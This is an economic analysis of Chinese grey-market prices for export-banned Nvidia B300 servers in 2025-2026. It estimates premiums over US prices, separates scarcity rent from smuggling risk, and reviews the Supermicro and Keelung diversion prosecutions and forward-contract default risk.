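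The September and October prices come from *倒卖B300* (2026), an investigation of B300 server resellers by the Chinese business magazine Caijing (财经杂志). At the start of December, three resellers told the South China Morning Post that the price had held at about 22 million yuan for a few weeks, according to an article about the interviews reposted on the website Freedom Bunker.

| Date | Spot price, million yuan | In dollars | Original report |
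|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | about 4 | $567,000 | Reuters, Financial Times |
| April 2026 | about 7 | $1.03 million | Reuters |
| June 2026 | over 8 | $1.18 million | Financial Times |
| September 2026 | over 15 | $2.24 million | Caijing |
| 10 October 2026 | over 17 | $2.54 million | Caijing |
| Late November 2026 | about 22 | $3.28 million | South China Morning Post |

The dollar figures use exchange rates of 7.05 yuan to the dollar in late 2025, 6.8 in April and June, and 6.7 from September, the rate that Caijing's conversions imply. Newspapers round more freely. The South China Morning Post, for example, converted 22 million yuan to "$3 million", which is about 9% too low at 6.7 yuan to the dollar.

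Other reported prices mostly fit the series. Caijing gives 5.5 to 7 million yuan for April, which puts Reuters' figure at the top of the range. Zhang Yilin, a broker, told the magazine that the two B300 servers he had brought from Japan, one in March and one in April, were together worth more than 10 million yuan in Shenzhen at the time. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives $2.8 million, or about 19 million yuan, for early November.

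*东南亚断货，国内英伟达B300现货价格暴涨三倍* (美股投资客, 2026), a post by an investment blogger, puts the price at about 7 million yuan at the start of 2026 and the latest Shenzhen quotation at 23 million on 19 November. But sources told both Reuters and the Financial Times that the price was 4 million in late 2025, so the blogger probably mistook the April price for the January one. The price roughly tripled if it began at 7 million and rose almost sixfold if it began at 4 million.

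### What the server costs in the United States

Estimates of the American price differ, even for the same month. The Financial Times put the typical retail price at about $400,000 in June, in a passage reproduced in OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*. In April, two of Reuters' sources had said it was about $550,000, up from around $500,000 in late 2025. Caijing also used $550,000 in October. The Washington Post estimated $500,000 to $600,000 in November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. The South China Morning Post found third-party listings at $770,000 to $1.2 million, depending on the hardware partner.

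The next table sets each Chinese price against each of these American prices.

| Date | $400,000 | $500,000 | $550,000 | $600,000 | $770,000 | $1.2 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 42% | 13% | 3% | −5% | −26% | −53% |
| April 2026 | 157% | 106% | 87% | 72% | 34% | −14% |
| June 2026 | 194% | 135% | 114% | 96% | 53% | −2% |
| September 2026 | 460% | 348% | 307% | 273% | 191% | 87% |
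| 10 October 2026 | 534% | 407% | 361% | 323% | 230% | 111% |
| Late November 2026 | 721% | 557% | 497% | 447% | 326% | 174% |

The negative figures help to rule out some combinations, because nobody would smuggle a server into China to sell it at a loss. Middlemen therefore can't have been paying $770,000 in late 2025. The listings may still be accurate for November 2026, because the American price was rising too. *英伟达AI服务器将涨价15%！1GW数据中心成本激增50亿美元* (衡宇, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, quotes an executive at a GPU cloud company whose server racks had recently risen in price by 2% to 3% a week. At 2.5% a week, a $550,000 server would reach $770,000 in about fourteen weeks. The article also reports that the prices of some server components moved by as much as 40% within a week.

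Memory costs were the main cause of the increase. According to The Next Web's *Nvidia AI server prices are rising more than 15%* (2026), Nvidia's largest customers learned in August that many servers would cost over 15% more from early 2027 because of memory costs. These costs are unrelated to export controls and raise the price of both diverted and lawful servers, so an analyst who still uses an American price from April will mistake part of the increase for a growing premium.

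But a listing is also an asking price, and large customers normally pay less. The $770,000 and $1.2 million servers may contain more memory or include services that a grey-market server lacks. The $550,000 figure was seven months old by late November, and later articles may have repeated it. A reasonable guess for the American price in late November is $600,000 to $770,000, which makes the Chinese price 4.3 to 5.5 times as high. The ratio falls to 2.5 if we use the highest American listing and the rounded Chinese price of $3 million.

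Some of the reports call these multiples premiums or markups. A price 2.5 times as high is a premium of 150%, so comparing the multiples with the percentages for earlier chips without converting them overstates the change.

### Tax and the small premium of late 2025

If the American price was $500,000, the premium in late 2025 was only 13%. *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million* (Thubron) converts 4 million yuan to $589,000, which would make the premium 18%, but Thubron seems to have used the June 2026 exchange rate.

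China's value-added tax on most imports is also 13%. If the 4 million yuan included the tax, the server cost about $502,000 before tax and the premium was almost zero, or 4% at Thubron's exchange rate. Reuters doesn't say whether its prices included tax.

Caijing found both practices in 2026. In September, Zhang was helping a customer buy four servers with AMD chips from a seller in Hong Kong. The import tax was 13%, but the seller would bear only 10%, and Zhang made several phone calls before the two sides agreed on a price. That month, another trader showed the magazine a purchase contract that listed a tax-inclusive price for B300 servers.

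A premium of zero before tax is hard to believe, because it would leave middlemen nothing for their work. If they avoided the tax, they had about $67,000 per server, or $8,400 per chip, to cover all their costs. Grunewald and Aird estimated that the shell-company method costs $4,700 per chip, which would leave about $30,000 per server. That would compensate for a 2% chance of being caught, using the same assumptions as for the B200, with a penalty worth twice the server.

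A lower American price would also explain the puzzle. Middlemen who could buy at $400,000 were selling at a premium of 42%, or 26% after paying Chinese tax. Both figures are below the 50% premium the Financial Times found for the B200 in July 2025. The export ban seems to have added fairly little to the purchase price of Nvidia's newest server in late 2025, at least for buyers willing to use a smuggler.

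Tax matters much less later on. If the late November price included it, the premium over $600,000 falls from 447% to 384%.

### How much the quotations can bear

All the prices in the series come from people who trade in the servers, most of whom spoke anonymously. The outlets' prices agree closely, but they all interviewed members of the same trade, and a seller who reads a price in Reuters can repeat it to the next reporter.

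Many of the people quoting prices have no servers. A broker whom Caijing calls Zhou Zijie flew to Shenzhen in August after hearing that there were a thousand B300 servers in the city. He went to a hotel where some server owners were supposedly staying and found forty or fifty people outside, all middlemen like himself. After nearly two months he had not completed a sale. Former restaurant owners, gold dealers and bitcoin miners had also joined the trade. Some supposed buyers weren't genuine either, and one sent him faked bank records.

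Even a real server may not be available at the quoted price. Zhou came closest to a deal with an owner who would sell one B300 server only to a buyer who also ordered eight more for later delivery. The true cost of that server therefore depended on what happened to the order for the other eight.

The latest price quotes are among the least certain. A seller in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market, after a few calls, offered the Washington Post's correspondent a B300 server for about $3 million. Others asked up to $3.4 million. Tom's Hardware mentions no purchase or test of a server in its account of the visit. The New York Post found similar prices in videos on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, but could not verify the offers, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's restricted AI servers advertised for $3 million in China*. People who knew the trade warned that many of the sellers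 could be middlemen or scammers.

It is also unclear how many buyers pay such prices. 美股投资客 reports a rent of 400,000 yuan a month for the same period. At that rate, a server bought for 23 million yuan would take almost five years to earn back its price, before electricity and repairs. Some buyers may need a server inside China and have no other way to get one, while others may hope to resell at a higher price.

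Documents support a large premium, though a smaller one than quoted prices imply. The contract Caijing saw in September set a price of 10.3 million yuan per server for delivery in four to eight weeks, when a server in stock cost over 15 million. The contract price before tax is $1.36 million, or 147% above an American price of $550,000. Because it is a forward price, it doesn't contradict the higher spot price, but it is the best evidence that buyers agreed to pay far more than Americans did.

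A loan secured on a rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips gives another indication of the price. Bloomberg used a public warranty database to trace the rack to a data centre in Shanghai, Freedom Bunker reports. A local company had pledged it as collateral for $14 million, which is about $194,000 per chip, or $1.6 million for eight. Banks normally lend less than they think the collateral is worth, so the rack may be worth more than that. But the bank may also have relied on the borrower's other assets, and a GB300 rack is a different product from a B300 server.

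B300 servers almost certainly reach China. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) describes Bloomberg's report that the AI company Moonshot rented 32 of them. Moonshot disputes the documents.

### Price rises and the events around them

Traders mainly attribute the price rise to enforcement. Reuters' sources said the scarcity followed the American prosecution in March of Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. Traders told the Financial Times their supply chains had suffered since the United States stepped up its investigations at the end of 2025. Taiwan and Malaysia also tightened their checks, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices*.

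| Period | Price, million yuan | Average rise per month | Events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 to end of April | 4 to 7 | 13% | More American investigations; Supermicro prosecution in March; surge in use of Chinese AI models |
| End of April to late June | 7 to 8 | 8% | Investigations in Taiwan and Malaysia, which began after the March prosecution |
| Late June to 10 October | 8 to 17 | 24% | Search of Nvidia's Taipei office in July; Taiwanese indictments in August |
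| 10 October to mid-November | 17 to 22 | 22% | Pressure on supplies from Southeast Asia; new American rule on remote access |
| Mid-November to start of December | about 22 | none | Nvidia's halt to shipments to four Southeast Asian countries |

The timing fits the traders' account only loosely, because the price rose fastest in the summer and autumn, several months after the Supermicro prosecution. Their explanation could still be right, since servers already in transit would have kept arriving and sellers could have drawn on their stocks. But with only one price every month or two, almost any increase will fall near some arrest or new rule. Nobody has published a daily price series, which might show a jump after the prosecution was announced.

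The effect of the November rule is slightly easier to judge. The rule took effect on 19 November, and 美股投资客 had already published the quotation of 23 million yuan that morning. Resellers cited by the South China Morning Post then described a steady price of about 22 million yuan. So prices didn't visibly jump after the rule took effect, although traders may have raised them in anticipation.

A steady price also wouldn't show that the rule was harmless. The rule restricts Chinese companies' use of chips in foreign data centres, and a company that loses access abroad may try to buy a server at home. In that case the rule raises the price by increasing demand, and the effects of enforcement and demand can't be clearly separated.

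Chinese demand had grown quickly even before then. MiniMax, Zhipu and Alibaba's Qwen each reported up to six or seven times as much token usage in February and March as in December, according to a Morgan Stanley note cited by The Standard. Tokens are the pieces of text that a language model processes, so token counts roughly measure how much customers use it. Morgan Stanley also says that Chinese models "nearly tripled" their share of global token usage in a year, but it gives figures of 5% and 32%, which is about a sixfold rise.

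This growth came in the same months as the Supermicro case, so the two causes are hard to separate. Semafor named both in its short report on the April price. Token usage is also a poor measure of how many servers companies need, because they can process more tokens with the same chips by using smaller models or better software.

### Separating Chinese from worldwide causes

Prices outside China show how much of the increase could have come from a worldwide shortage. The American price of a B300 server rose by 10% between late 2025 and April 2026, according to Reuters, while the Chinese price rose by 75% in yuan. Demand outside China was growing faster than the American server price suggests. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* found that one-year rents for an H100 rose almost 40% between October 2025 and March 2026. If the Chinese price of a B300 server had risen by 40%, it would have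 reached 5.6 million yuan instead of 7 million.

The gap then grew much wider between April and late November, as the Chinese price tripled and the middle of the American estimates rose by less than half. After the November rule, many used B300 systems came up for sale outside China, and some server sellers offered discounts and faster delivery, according to notes from banks that Freedom Bunker quotes. Buyers in Shenzhen were still paying 22 million yuan, which a worldwide shortage can't explain.

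The remaining causes are specific to China, and enforcement is only one of them. If smugglers could bring in at most 500 servers a month and Chinese demand doubled, the price would rise steeply even if smuggling became no riskier. The gap between Chinese and American prices shows that the border separates the two markets, but the gap could grow even if the border became no harder to cross.

When Chinese customs officials stopped imports of the H200, customers who couldn't get one had another reason to bid for a B300. Traders told the Financial Times that the H200 had been relatively plentiful in China before that, and that the shortage then became worse. Some buyers still completed their purchase in Hong Kong and brought the chips in unofficially, for example inside servers that customs would allow. But traders said nobody dared to do this on a large scale, because Chinese rules were more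 dangerous to break than American ones.

### A100 servers and the RTX 6000 Pro

Older and smaller hardware also became much more expensive. Between late 2025 and June 2026, the price of a server with A100 chips rose from about 200,000 yuan to about 600,000. The RTX 6000 Pro, a workstation card from Nvidia with 96 gigabytes of memory, went from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000. The price of a B300 server doubled over roughly the same period.

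| Product | Start of period | June 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| B300 server | 4 million yuan | over 8 million yuan | over 100% |
| A100 server | 200,000 yuan | 600,000 yuan | 200% |
| RTX 6000 Pro card | 50,000 yuan | up to 130,000 yuan | up to 160% |

The A100 is the more useful test of whether buyers were paying for smugglers' risk. Nvidia could sell it lawfully in China until October 2022, so many of the A100s on sale in 2026 had probably been in the country for a long time. Their price tripled even though their owners didn't need to get them past American investigators and a higher chance of arrest in Taiwan or Malaysia didn't raise their costs.

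Most of that increase must be scarcity rent. One trader told the Financial Times that A100s sold almost as soon as they went on sale, because companies had no choice but to buy old hardware. The price of one B300 server in late 2025 would have bought twenty A100 servers at the time, but only thirteen by June.

The rise in A100 prices rules out the idea that chip prices rose only because smugglers charged more for their risk, but it doesn't show why newer chips were scarce. Buyers who can't get B300s turn to A100s and push up their price, whether enforcement has cut the supply of B300s or demand has outgrown an unchanged supply.

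The RTX 6000 Pro is easier to smuggle than a server because a single card doesn't require a shell company that can pass for a cloud provider. Investigations of large server-smuggling networks should therefore affect it less, yet its price rose by a larger percentage than the B300 server's. This is some evidence that demand helped raise prices, since the card was popular with start-ups that wanted to run large language models.

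The Financial Times reported in May that China had put a gaming chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market on a list of banned imports, which may have sent some buyers to the RTX 6000 Pro. The card also became more expensive for reasons unrelated to China. 衡宇 lists it among several Nvidia products whose prices rose in 2026, along with gaming cards whose market prices had risen by up to 27% to 39% since the summer. But increases of that size would account for only a small part of a 160% rise.

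Tom's Hardware mentions Huawei's Ascend 950PR, a Chinese inference chip, as an alternative that could eventually relieve the shortage. In mid-2026 Huawei could not yet meet much of the demand, because its output was still limited and its software lagged well behind Nvidia's.

### Why high prices did not bring more servers

Compensation for risk explains even less of the later B300 prices. If a server costs $600,000 in the United States, moving it costs $4,700 per chip and the penalty is worth twice the server, risk alone would justify a price of $3.28 million only if the chance of being caught were 59%. In April, with an American price of $550,000, that chance was 21%. Even a smuggler who feared prison enough to value the penalty at ten times the server would have to expect capture more than one time in four. There is no record of seizures on nearly that scale, so most of the late November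 premium was probably scarcity rent.

Profits this large should attract more smugglers. High profits seem to have done so in mid-2025, when the price of a B200 server fell as more servers arrived. But in 2026 the gap between the American and Chinese prices of a B300 server grew to more than $2.5 million, and the Chinese price kept rising until mid-November, so something prevented middlemen from bringing in enough servers to take advantage of the gap.

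Enforcement is the most plausible obstacle. Middlemen need a supplier willing to sell them servers and a country to ship them through, and investigators were targeting both. Traders consistently said supply was shrinking, which growing demand alone would not cause. One trader told the New York Post that stocks could run out within two or three months. Such a warning helps a seller close a deal, so it deserves less weight than the fact that the price did not fall.

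Speculation may have made the shortage worse. An owner who expects to get 17 million yuan for a server next month has a reason not to sell it for 15 million today, and the many new middlemen suggest that people were betting on further increases. Most likely, rapidly growing demand pushed the price up and enforcement stopped supply from catching up. But without counts of the servers that arrived, nobody can say how much of the increase would have happened anyway.

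## What it costs to get servers past sellers' checks: the Supermicro and Keelung prosecutions

Two criminal cases show where some of the premium goes. In March 2026, the US government charged three people connected with Supermicro, a Californian server maker, over about $2.5 billion of servers. In August, prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, charged nine people over an order for 130 B300 servers, 74 of which reached China. The Keelung prosecutors put the profit at about $286,000 per server, and the known costs of getting past the sellers' checks were a small fraction of that.

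### The Supermicro indictment

The Department of Justice press release *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* names Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, who co-founded Supermicro and sat on its board; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a sales manager in its Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, an outside contractor. Prosecutors say that a company in Southeast Asia posed as the user of the servers and passed them on to buyers in China. According to The Straits Times' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*, the scheme allegedly began around October 2023 and involved H100, H200 and B200 chips.

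The $2.5 billion is the value of the servers bought in 2024 and 2025, according to the trade publication Converge Digest, though news reports often describe all of it as smuggled. Prosecutors say about $510 million worth of servers went to China between late April and mid-May 2025 alone. How much of the rest also went there has yet to be decided at trial.

Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. The court plans to sentence him in September 2027. His plea doesn't prove the charges against Liaw and Chang. Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and the court set his trial for 2 November 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, Chang was still a fugitive in October, and the servers went through a Thai company to Alibaba, which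 denies receiving them. Prosecutors have charged neither Supermicro nor Nvidia.

### The Keelung case

Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) lists eight people charged with breach of trust and forgery. They include a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan office, two sales managers at Supermicro's Taiwan subsidiary and the chief executive of Albatron, which distributes Supermicro's servers. The others are the president of the server seller Flying Tiger, a manager at the data centre company Chief Telecom, and the heads of a trading company and a customs broker. A ninth man faces a related charge over false invoices. The authorities are still looking for the head of Flying Tiger, whom they have not yet charged.

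Flying Tiger allegedly told Supermicro that it would install all 130 servers in Taiwan. Prosecutors say that between January and April 2026, 16 went directly to China, 50 went through Indonesia and eight went through Japan and Hong Kong. Taiwanese customs officers stopped the last 56 and asked for an export licence. Albatron's chief executive has confessed, but the claims against the others are unproven.

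The Taiwanese coast guard discovered the trade partly by luck, while investigating drug smuggling, according to 聯合新聞網's *營造假機房…高階AI伺服器非法轉賣 內神通外鬼撈6億*.

### How each check creates a cost

The public accounts of the two cases name much the same kinds of cost.

| Kind of cost | Supermicro case | Keelung case |
|---|---|---|
| Front company | Company in Southeast Asia posing as the user | Flying Tiger as declared user, and a company in Japan |
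| Complicit staff | Supermicro's co-founder and a sales manager | Managers at Nvidia, Supermicro, Albatron and Chief Telecom |
| Financing by a third party | None reported | Albatron paid for the servers in advance |
| Staged inspection | Thousands of replica servers | Data centre too small for the order |
| Extra shipping | Taiwan and Southeast Asia | Indonesia, Japan and Hong Kong |

Nvidia and Supermicro had three main checks on a buyer in Taiwan. Nvidia had to put the buyer on a list of approved customers, and the buyer had to state in writing who would use the servers and for what. For larger orders, staff from both companies also had to visit the site. Accounts differ on whether the threshold for a visit was eight servers or nine.

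Once a seller has approved a middleman's front company, the middleman may have to accept a worse deal to keep that approval. Flying Tiger was on Nvidia's approved list, though prosecutors haven't disclosed how it got there. When its original buyer couldn't pay, Flying Tiger feared losing its place if it didn't complete the order, according to 聯合新聞網's *輝達、美超微爆內鬼！高階AI伺服器非法輸陸 8人起訴*. Albatron then allegedly found it a buyer in China.

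An end-use statement costs nothing to write, so it mainly creates a legal risk for whoever signs it. Flying Tiger's president allegedly declared that his company was the end user and would not export the servers to anyone under American sanctions. Prosecutors now cite that statement in their case against him.

The site visit is the most expensive check to pass honestly, because 130 servers need a data centre with enough electricity and network capacity. Chief Telecom had too little of both. Prosecutors say that its manager made Flying Tiger's rented space look like a working facility, and that the Nvidia manager hid the problem from colleagues who came to inspect. The middlemen thus passed the check with the help of a few employees instead of paying for a suitable data centre.

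Supermicro's review also covered the source of a buyer's money. 聯合新聞網's *高階AI伺服器非法輸出案起訴8人 美超微未涉案協理「因拿封口費」成被告* reports that Albatron bought the servers on Flying Tiger's behalf and advanced the money, which kept Flying Tiger's finances out of the review. As an illustration of what such credit costs, borrowing $32 million for three months at 10% a year to buy 64 servers at $500,000 each would add $12,500 to the cost of each server.

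Smugglers ship servers through extra countries mainly to get around customs controls, not sellers' checks. For each extra country, they need a company there to receive the goods, and another customs service has a chance to stop them.

### Why fixed costs favour large schemes

Some of these costs hardly depend on the number of servers. For illustration, if a front company and a staged site cost $1 million in total, they would add $125,000 per server to an order for eight and $7,700 per server to an order for 130. If the $2.5 billion in the American case was spent on servers at $300,000 each, it paid for about 8,300 of them, and the $1 million would add only $120 to each.

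Such checks can make small schemes unprofitable while barely affecting large ones. The smallest orders are exempt, which weakens even that effect and puts the heaviest burden on orders just above the threshold.

The cost of deceiving an inspector who counts machines grows with the size of the order. Fortune (2026) reports that the defendants in the American case allegedly stored thousands of replica servers in a warehouse to deceive auditors. At an invented price of $3,000, each replica would add 1% to the cost of a $300,000 server, whether the scheme involved ten servers or ten thousand. Testing whether the machines can compute would make the deception far more expensive, because a replica would need real chips to pass.

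Large schemes also involve more people who can find out and demand money. In the Keelung case, the second Supermicro manager allegedly learned from an internal stock system that his colleague was selling servers to a Chinese customer. Prosecutors say he hinted at what he knew and the colleague agreed to give him a share.

### Who earned what at Keelung

The Keelung figures are unusual because they separate the organiser's profit from what some of his alleged helpers received.

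| Recipient | Reported amount | In US dollars | Per server that reached China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of Flying Tiger | over NT$670 million | $21.2 million | $286,000 |
| Three people accused of taking money from Albatron | NT$39.16 million | $1.24 million | $16,700 |
| Two Supermicro managers, in bonuses | over NT$3 million | $95,000 | $1,300 |
| Albatron's chief executive, in bonuses | over NT$160,000 | $5,000 | $70 |

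The $21.2 million must be profit, as 大纪元's *涉走私英伟达芯片至中国 台湾8人遭起诉* (2026) also describes it. Focus Taiwan calls it "illicit proceeds", which could mean total sales, but that would put the price of each B300 server at $286,000, and none costs that little.

The known payments to helpers add up to about $18,000 per server, or 6% of the organiser's profit. The organiser himself spent less than this, because the bonuses came from the helpers' own employers. The $1.24 million came from Albatron, allegedly through invoices for installation work that nobody did. Albatron's chief executive had expected a bonus of NT$6 million, about $190,000, but received only a small part of it.

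The list is incomplete. The published accounts don't give the earnings of the customs broker or the head of the trading company, and they include no payment to the Nvidia manager. The second Supermicro manager's share of his colleague's gains is also unknown. In the American case, the Southeast Asian company's margin and Sun's broker fee are not public.

Most of the 74 servers left Taiwan in January and February 2026. If the Chinese price rose steadily from 4 million yuan in late 2025 to 7 million in April, it was about 5 million yuan, or $720,000, in those months. The gap between that and an American price of $500,000 is $220,000, less than the profit prosecutors report. Flying Tiger may have paid less for the servers, since a purchase price of about $430,000 would fit both the estimated Chinese price and the reported profit. It may also have sold them at an unusually high price, or prosecutors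 may not have deducted all its expenses. Whatever the explanation, most of the premium seems to have gone to the organiser rather than towards getting past the checks.

But that profit doesn't account for the 56 servers that never left Taiwan. At $430,000 each, they cost about $24 million, more than the profit on the other 74. If the authorities confiscate them, the scheme as a whole will have lost money, although Albatron may bear part of the loss because it advanced the funds. If the authorities release them, the owner can sell them lawfully and recover most of the cost.

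### Payments in other American cases

Buyers financed the scheme themselves in the case of Alan Hao Hsu, the Texas businessman who bought H100 baseboards from Lenovo. Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in a case involving $160 million of H100 and H200 chips, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Prosecutors said the company had almost no assets and ran on more than $50 million in transfers from companies and individuals with ties to China, and that officials had kept about $100 million of chips from leaving the country. The transfers would cover most of the remaining $60 million, so the buyers probably carried much of the financial risk.

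A Florida case involves much smaller sums. Four people allegedly sent 400 A100s to China and received $3.89 million from China, according to The Western Journal's *DOJ Announces Charges Against 3 Chinese Men Accused of Trying to Smuggle*. American officials stopped two later exports, one of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 separate H200s. The payments come to $9,725 per A100 delivered, close to the chip's normal price of about $10,000 in 2023. The total doesn't show whether the money covered the chips, which would have left little for the middlemen, or was a fee on top of the purchase price, in which case they earned almost as much as the chips cost.

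In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people with seeking millions of dollars' worth of chips from a Californian hardware company to ship through Thailand, according to MCAC's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged with Conspiring to Smuggle Artificial* (2026). Later that year the authorities arrested the chief executive of another Californian technology company in connection with $300 million of Nvidia servers.

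### Penalties and compensation for risk

The Keelung prosecutors want the five-year maximum sentence for the Nvidia manager, the two Supermicro managers and the head of the trading company. They have asked for three years each for the Chief Telecom manager and Flying Tiger's president, and 18 months for the customs broker. They recommend leniency for Albatron's chief executive because he confessed and cooperated.

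American penalties are much heavier. ServerNews' *Соучредитель Supermicro с соучастником отрицают участие в контрабанде ИИ-чипов NVIDIA в Китай* lists maximum prison terms of 20 years for conspiring to violate export control law and five years each for conspiring to smuggle goods and conspiring to defraud the United States.

The Keelung figures can be used to estimate how much of a markup might be compensation for risk. The estimate is only illustrative, because nobody knows the chance of being caught or how much the defendants would pay to avoid a year in prison. The sentences that prosecutors want add up to 27.5 years, and five more for the head of Flying Tiger would make 32.5. If the defendants would pay $1 million to avoid each year, the penalty is equivalent to $250,000 for each of the 130 servers.

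Suppose also that each server costs $430,000 and sells for $716,000, a markup of $286,000. Expenses are $40,000 per server, slightly above Grunewald and Aird's estimate of $4,700 per chip for the shell-company method. If the authorities discover the scheme, the organiser loses every server before any buyer has paid. The break-even formula then divides the markup as follows.

| Chance of being caught | Expenses | Risk compensation | Scarcity rent |
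|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $40,000 | $38,000 | $208,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $80,000 | $166,000 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $180,000 | $66,000 |
| 25% | $40,000 | $240,000 | $6,000 |

If the chance of being caught is 10%, 58% of the markup is scarcity rent. If the chance is about 25%, the rent disappears and the scheme only breaks even. A person who expects to escape, as Flying Tiger's head has so far, would also give the penalty less weight, which would leave more rent.

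The risk of prison also adds less to the cost of each server as a scheme grows. If the three men in the American case each faced 30 years, and a year in prison is valued at $1 million, the total would be $90 million, or less than $11,000 for each of the 8,300 servers. Longer sentences may deter individual employees from helping, but they add little to the price of a server when a few people divert thousands.

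The companies whose servers were diverted also suffered losses. Supermicro's shares fell by more than a quarter after the American charges, cutting its market value by about $6 billion. Supermicro's board hired a law firm, which brought in forensic accountants, according to Fortune. The Keelung prosecutors say that the scheme there led to late deliveries, compensation payments to customers and compulsory inspections of exported products. Such losses give server makers a strong reason to check their own sales staff.

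### Megaspeed and Nvidia's account of diversion

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, publicly denied for much of this period that chips were being diverted. On 17 May 2025 he said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", according to CBS News' *After evasive House hearing, here's what Jensen Huang previously said about China*. If the American indictment is right, Supermicro servers worth about $510 million had gone to China in the few weeks before he spoke. He also said Nvidia had repeatedly tested and sampled data centres around the world and found no diversion.

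In June 2025 Nvidia's general counsel barred sales to Megaspeed, a data centre operator based in Singapore. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later told senators that the ban followed blocked inspections of some shipments. The Justice Department is investigating whether Megaspeed smuggled Nvidia chips into China, which it denies. Senator Elizabeth Warren said that some of its chips were reportedly turning up in Shanghai (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Huang said that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling but was still investigating. He has also acknowledged an affair with a former Megaspeed executive that he didn't report to Nvidia's board, so his word about the company is weaker evidence than an independent inspection would be.

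Huang changed his account in December 2026, when he testified to Congress. Lawmakers disagreed about what he said in a closed session with House members on 1 December. The Irish Times' *Jensen Huang admits Nvidia chips were smuggled into China* (2026) cites several lawmakers as saying he admitted that Nvidia chips had been smuggled. But WXXI News' *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security* (2026) reports that Gregory Meeks, a senior Democrat at the session, said Huang had acknowledged that American AI chips were diverted without specifically saying they were Nvidia's.

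He was clearer at a public Senate hearing two days later. Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* quotes him as saying, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled, with our chips in it." The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) also reports the admission. Huang maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly diverted chips or broken export law.

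He blamed a complicated supply chain, saying the smuggling happened among "our customers' customers' customer". Flying Tiger was about that far from Nvidia, since it bought from Supermicro through Albatron. But Nvidia had approved Flying Tiger itself and sent staff to inspect the site, so the supply chain alone doesn't explain what happened at Keelung. If the prosecutors are right, the checks failed because Nvidia relied on a manager who was helping the buyer.

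Huang told the senators that Nvidia would appoint a new chief compliance officer, create a board committee on export controls and deploy tracking software called Fleet Intelligence. The software could be the most useful of the three against a scheme like the one at Keelung, if it reports where servers are running without relying on the buyer or local sales staff.

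## Waiting times and broken contracts in the B300 trade

In September 2026 a buyer in Shenzhen could pay over 15 million yuan for a B300 server in stock, or 10.3 million for one that a seller promised within two months. For most buyers, avoiding the wait was worth less than a fifth of the price difference. The risk that the cheaper server would never arrive probably explains most of the rest, because sellers could make millions of yuan by breaking their contracts and had little to fear from the courts.

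### Two prices for delivery in October

Li Ling works for a company that improves the performance of cut-down Nvidia chips and also buys servers for Chinese customers through Nvidia's agents. In early August he told Caijing that a B300 server for delivery to Shenzhen cost $1.35 million (about 9.06 million yuan) and would take roughly 8 to 12 weeks. On 8 September he sent the magazine a purchase contract priced at 10.3 million yuan per server, including tax, with delivery in batches over 4 to 8 weeks.

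Tax could account for almost all of the 14% difference between the two prices, which were both for delivery at about the same time, mostly in October. Li's August price was given without any mention of tax, and adding China's 13% value-added tax would bring it to 10.24 million yuan. So the forward price may hardly have moved, although Caijing describes a rise of a million yuan in one month.

### What the 4.7 million yuan pays for

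The September contract price was about 4.7 million yuan, or 31%, below the spot price. One way to value the wait is by the cost of renting a server in the meantime. The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China* gives rents of up to 190,000 yuan a month in April, on a one-year contract, and an investment blog reported 400,000 yuan a month in November. At those rents, four to eight weeks would cost 175,000 to 740,000 yuan, or 4% to 16% of the price gap. Renting for a few weeks would probably cost more per month than renting for a year, but even at double these rents the wait would explain less than a third of the gap.

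Traders don't seem to have expected the shortage to ease, an expectation that would also have lowered the forward price. Li said prices were rising steeply every week, and the spot price passed 17 million yuan by 10 October. A buyer who trusted the contract would have expected to get a server worth at least 15 million yuan for 10.3 million.

How much distrust would justify the discount depends on what buyers lose when a seller defaults. Let S be the spot price, F the forward price, w the cost of waiting and R the buyer's net loss on the failed contract, meaning any advance payment that the seller keeps minus any penalty that he pays. If a disappointed buyer then buys at the spot price, the two options cost the same on average when the chance of default is

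(S − F − w) / (S − F + R)

The table assumes that the spot price stays at 15 million yuan and the wait costs 500,000.

| What happens after a default | Chance of default that justifies the discount |
|---|---|
| Seller refunds everything and pays a 30% penalty | none is high enough |
| Seller refunds everything but pays no penalty | 89% |
| Buyer had paid half in advance and loses it | 43% |
| Buyer had paid in full and loses it all | 28% |

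If sellers reliably paid the 30% penalty in the contract, the forward purchase would be the better deal even if default were certain. The buyer would receive about 3.1 million yuan, buy a server in stock and pay a net 11.9 million plus the cost of the wait. So buyers can't have expected sellers to pay the penalty in full. They probably feared losing money they had paid in advance.

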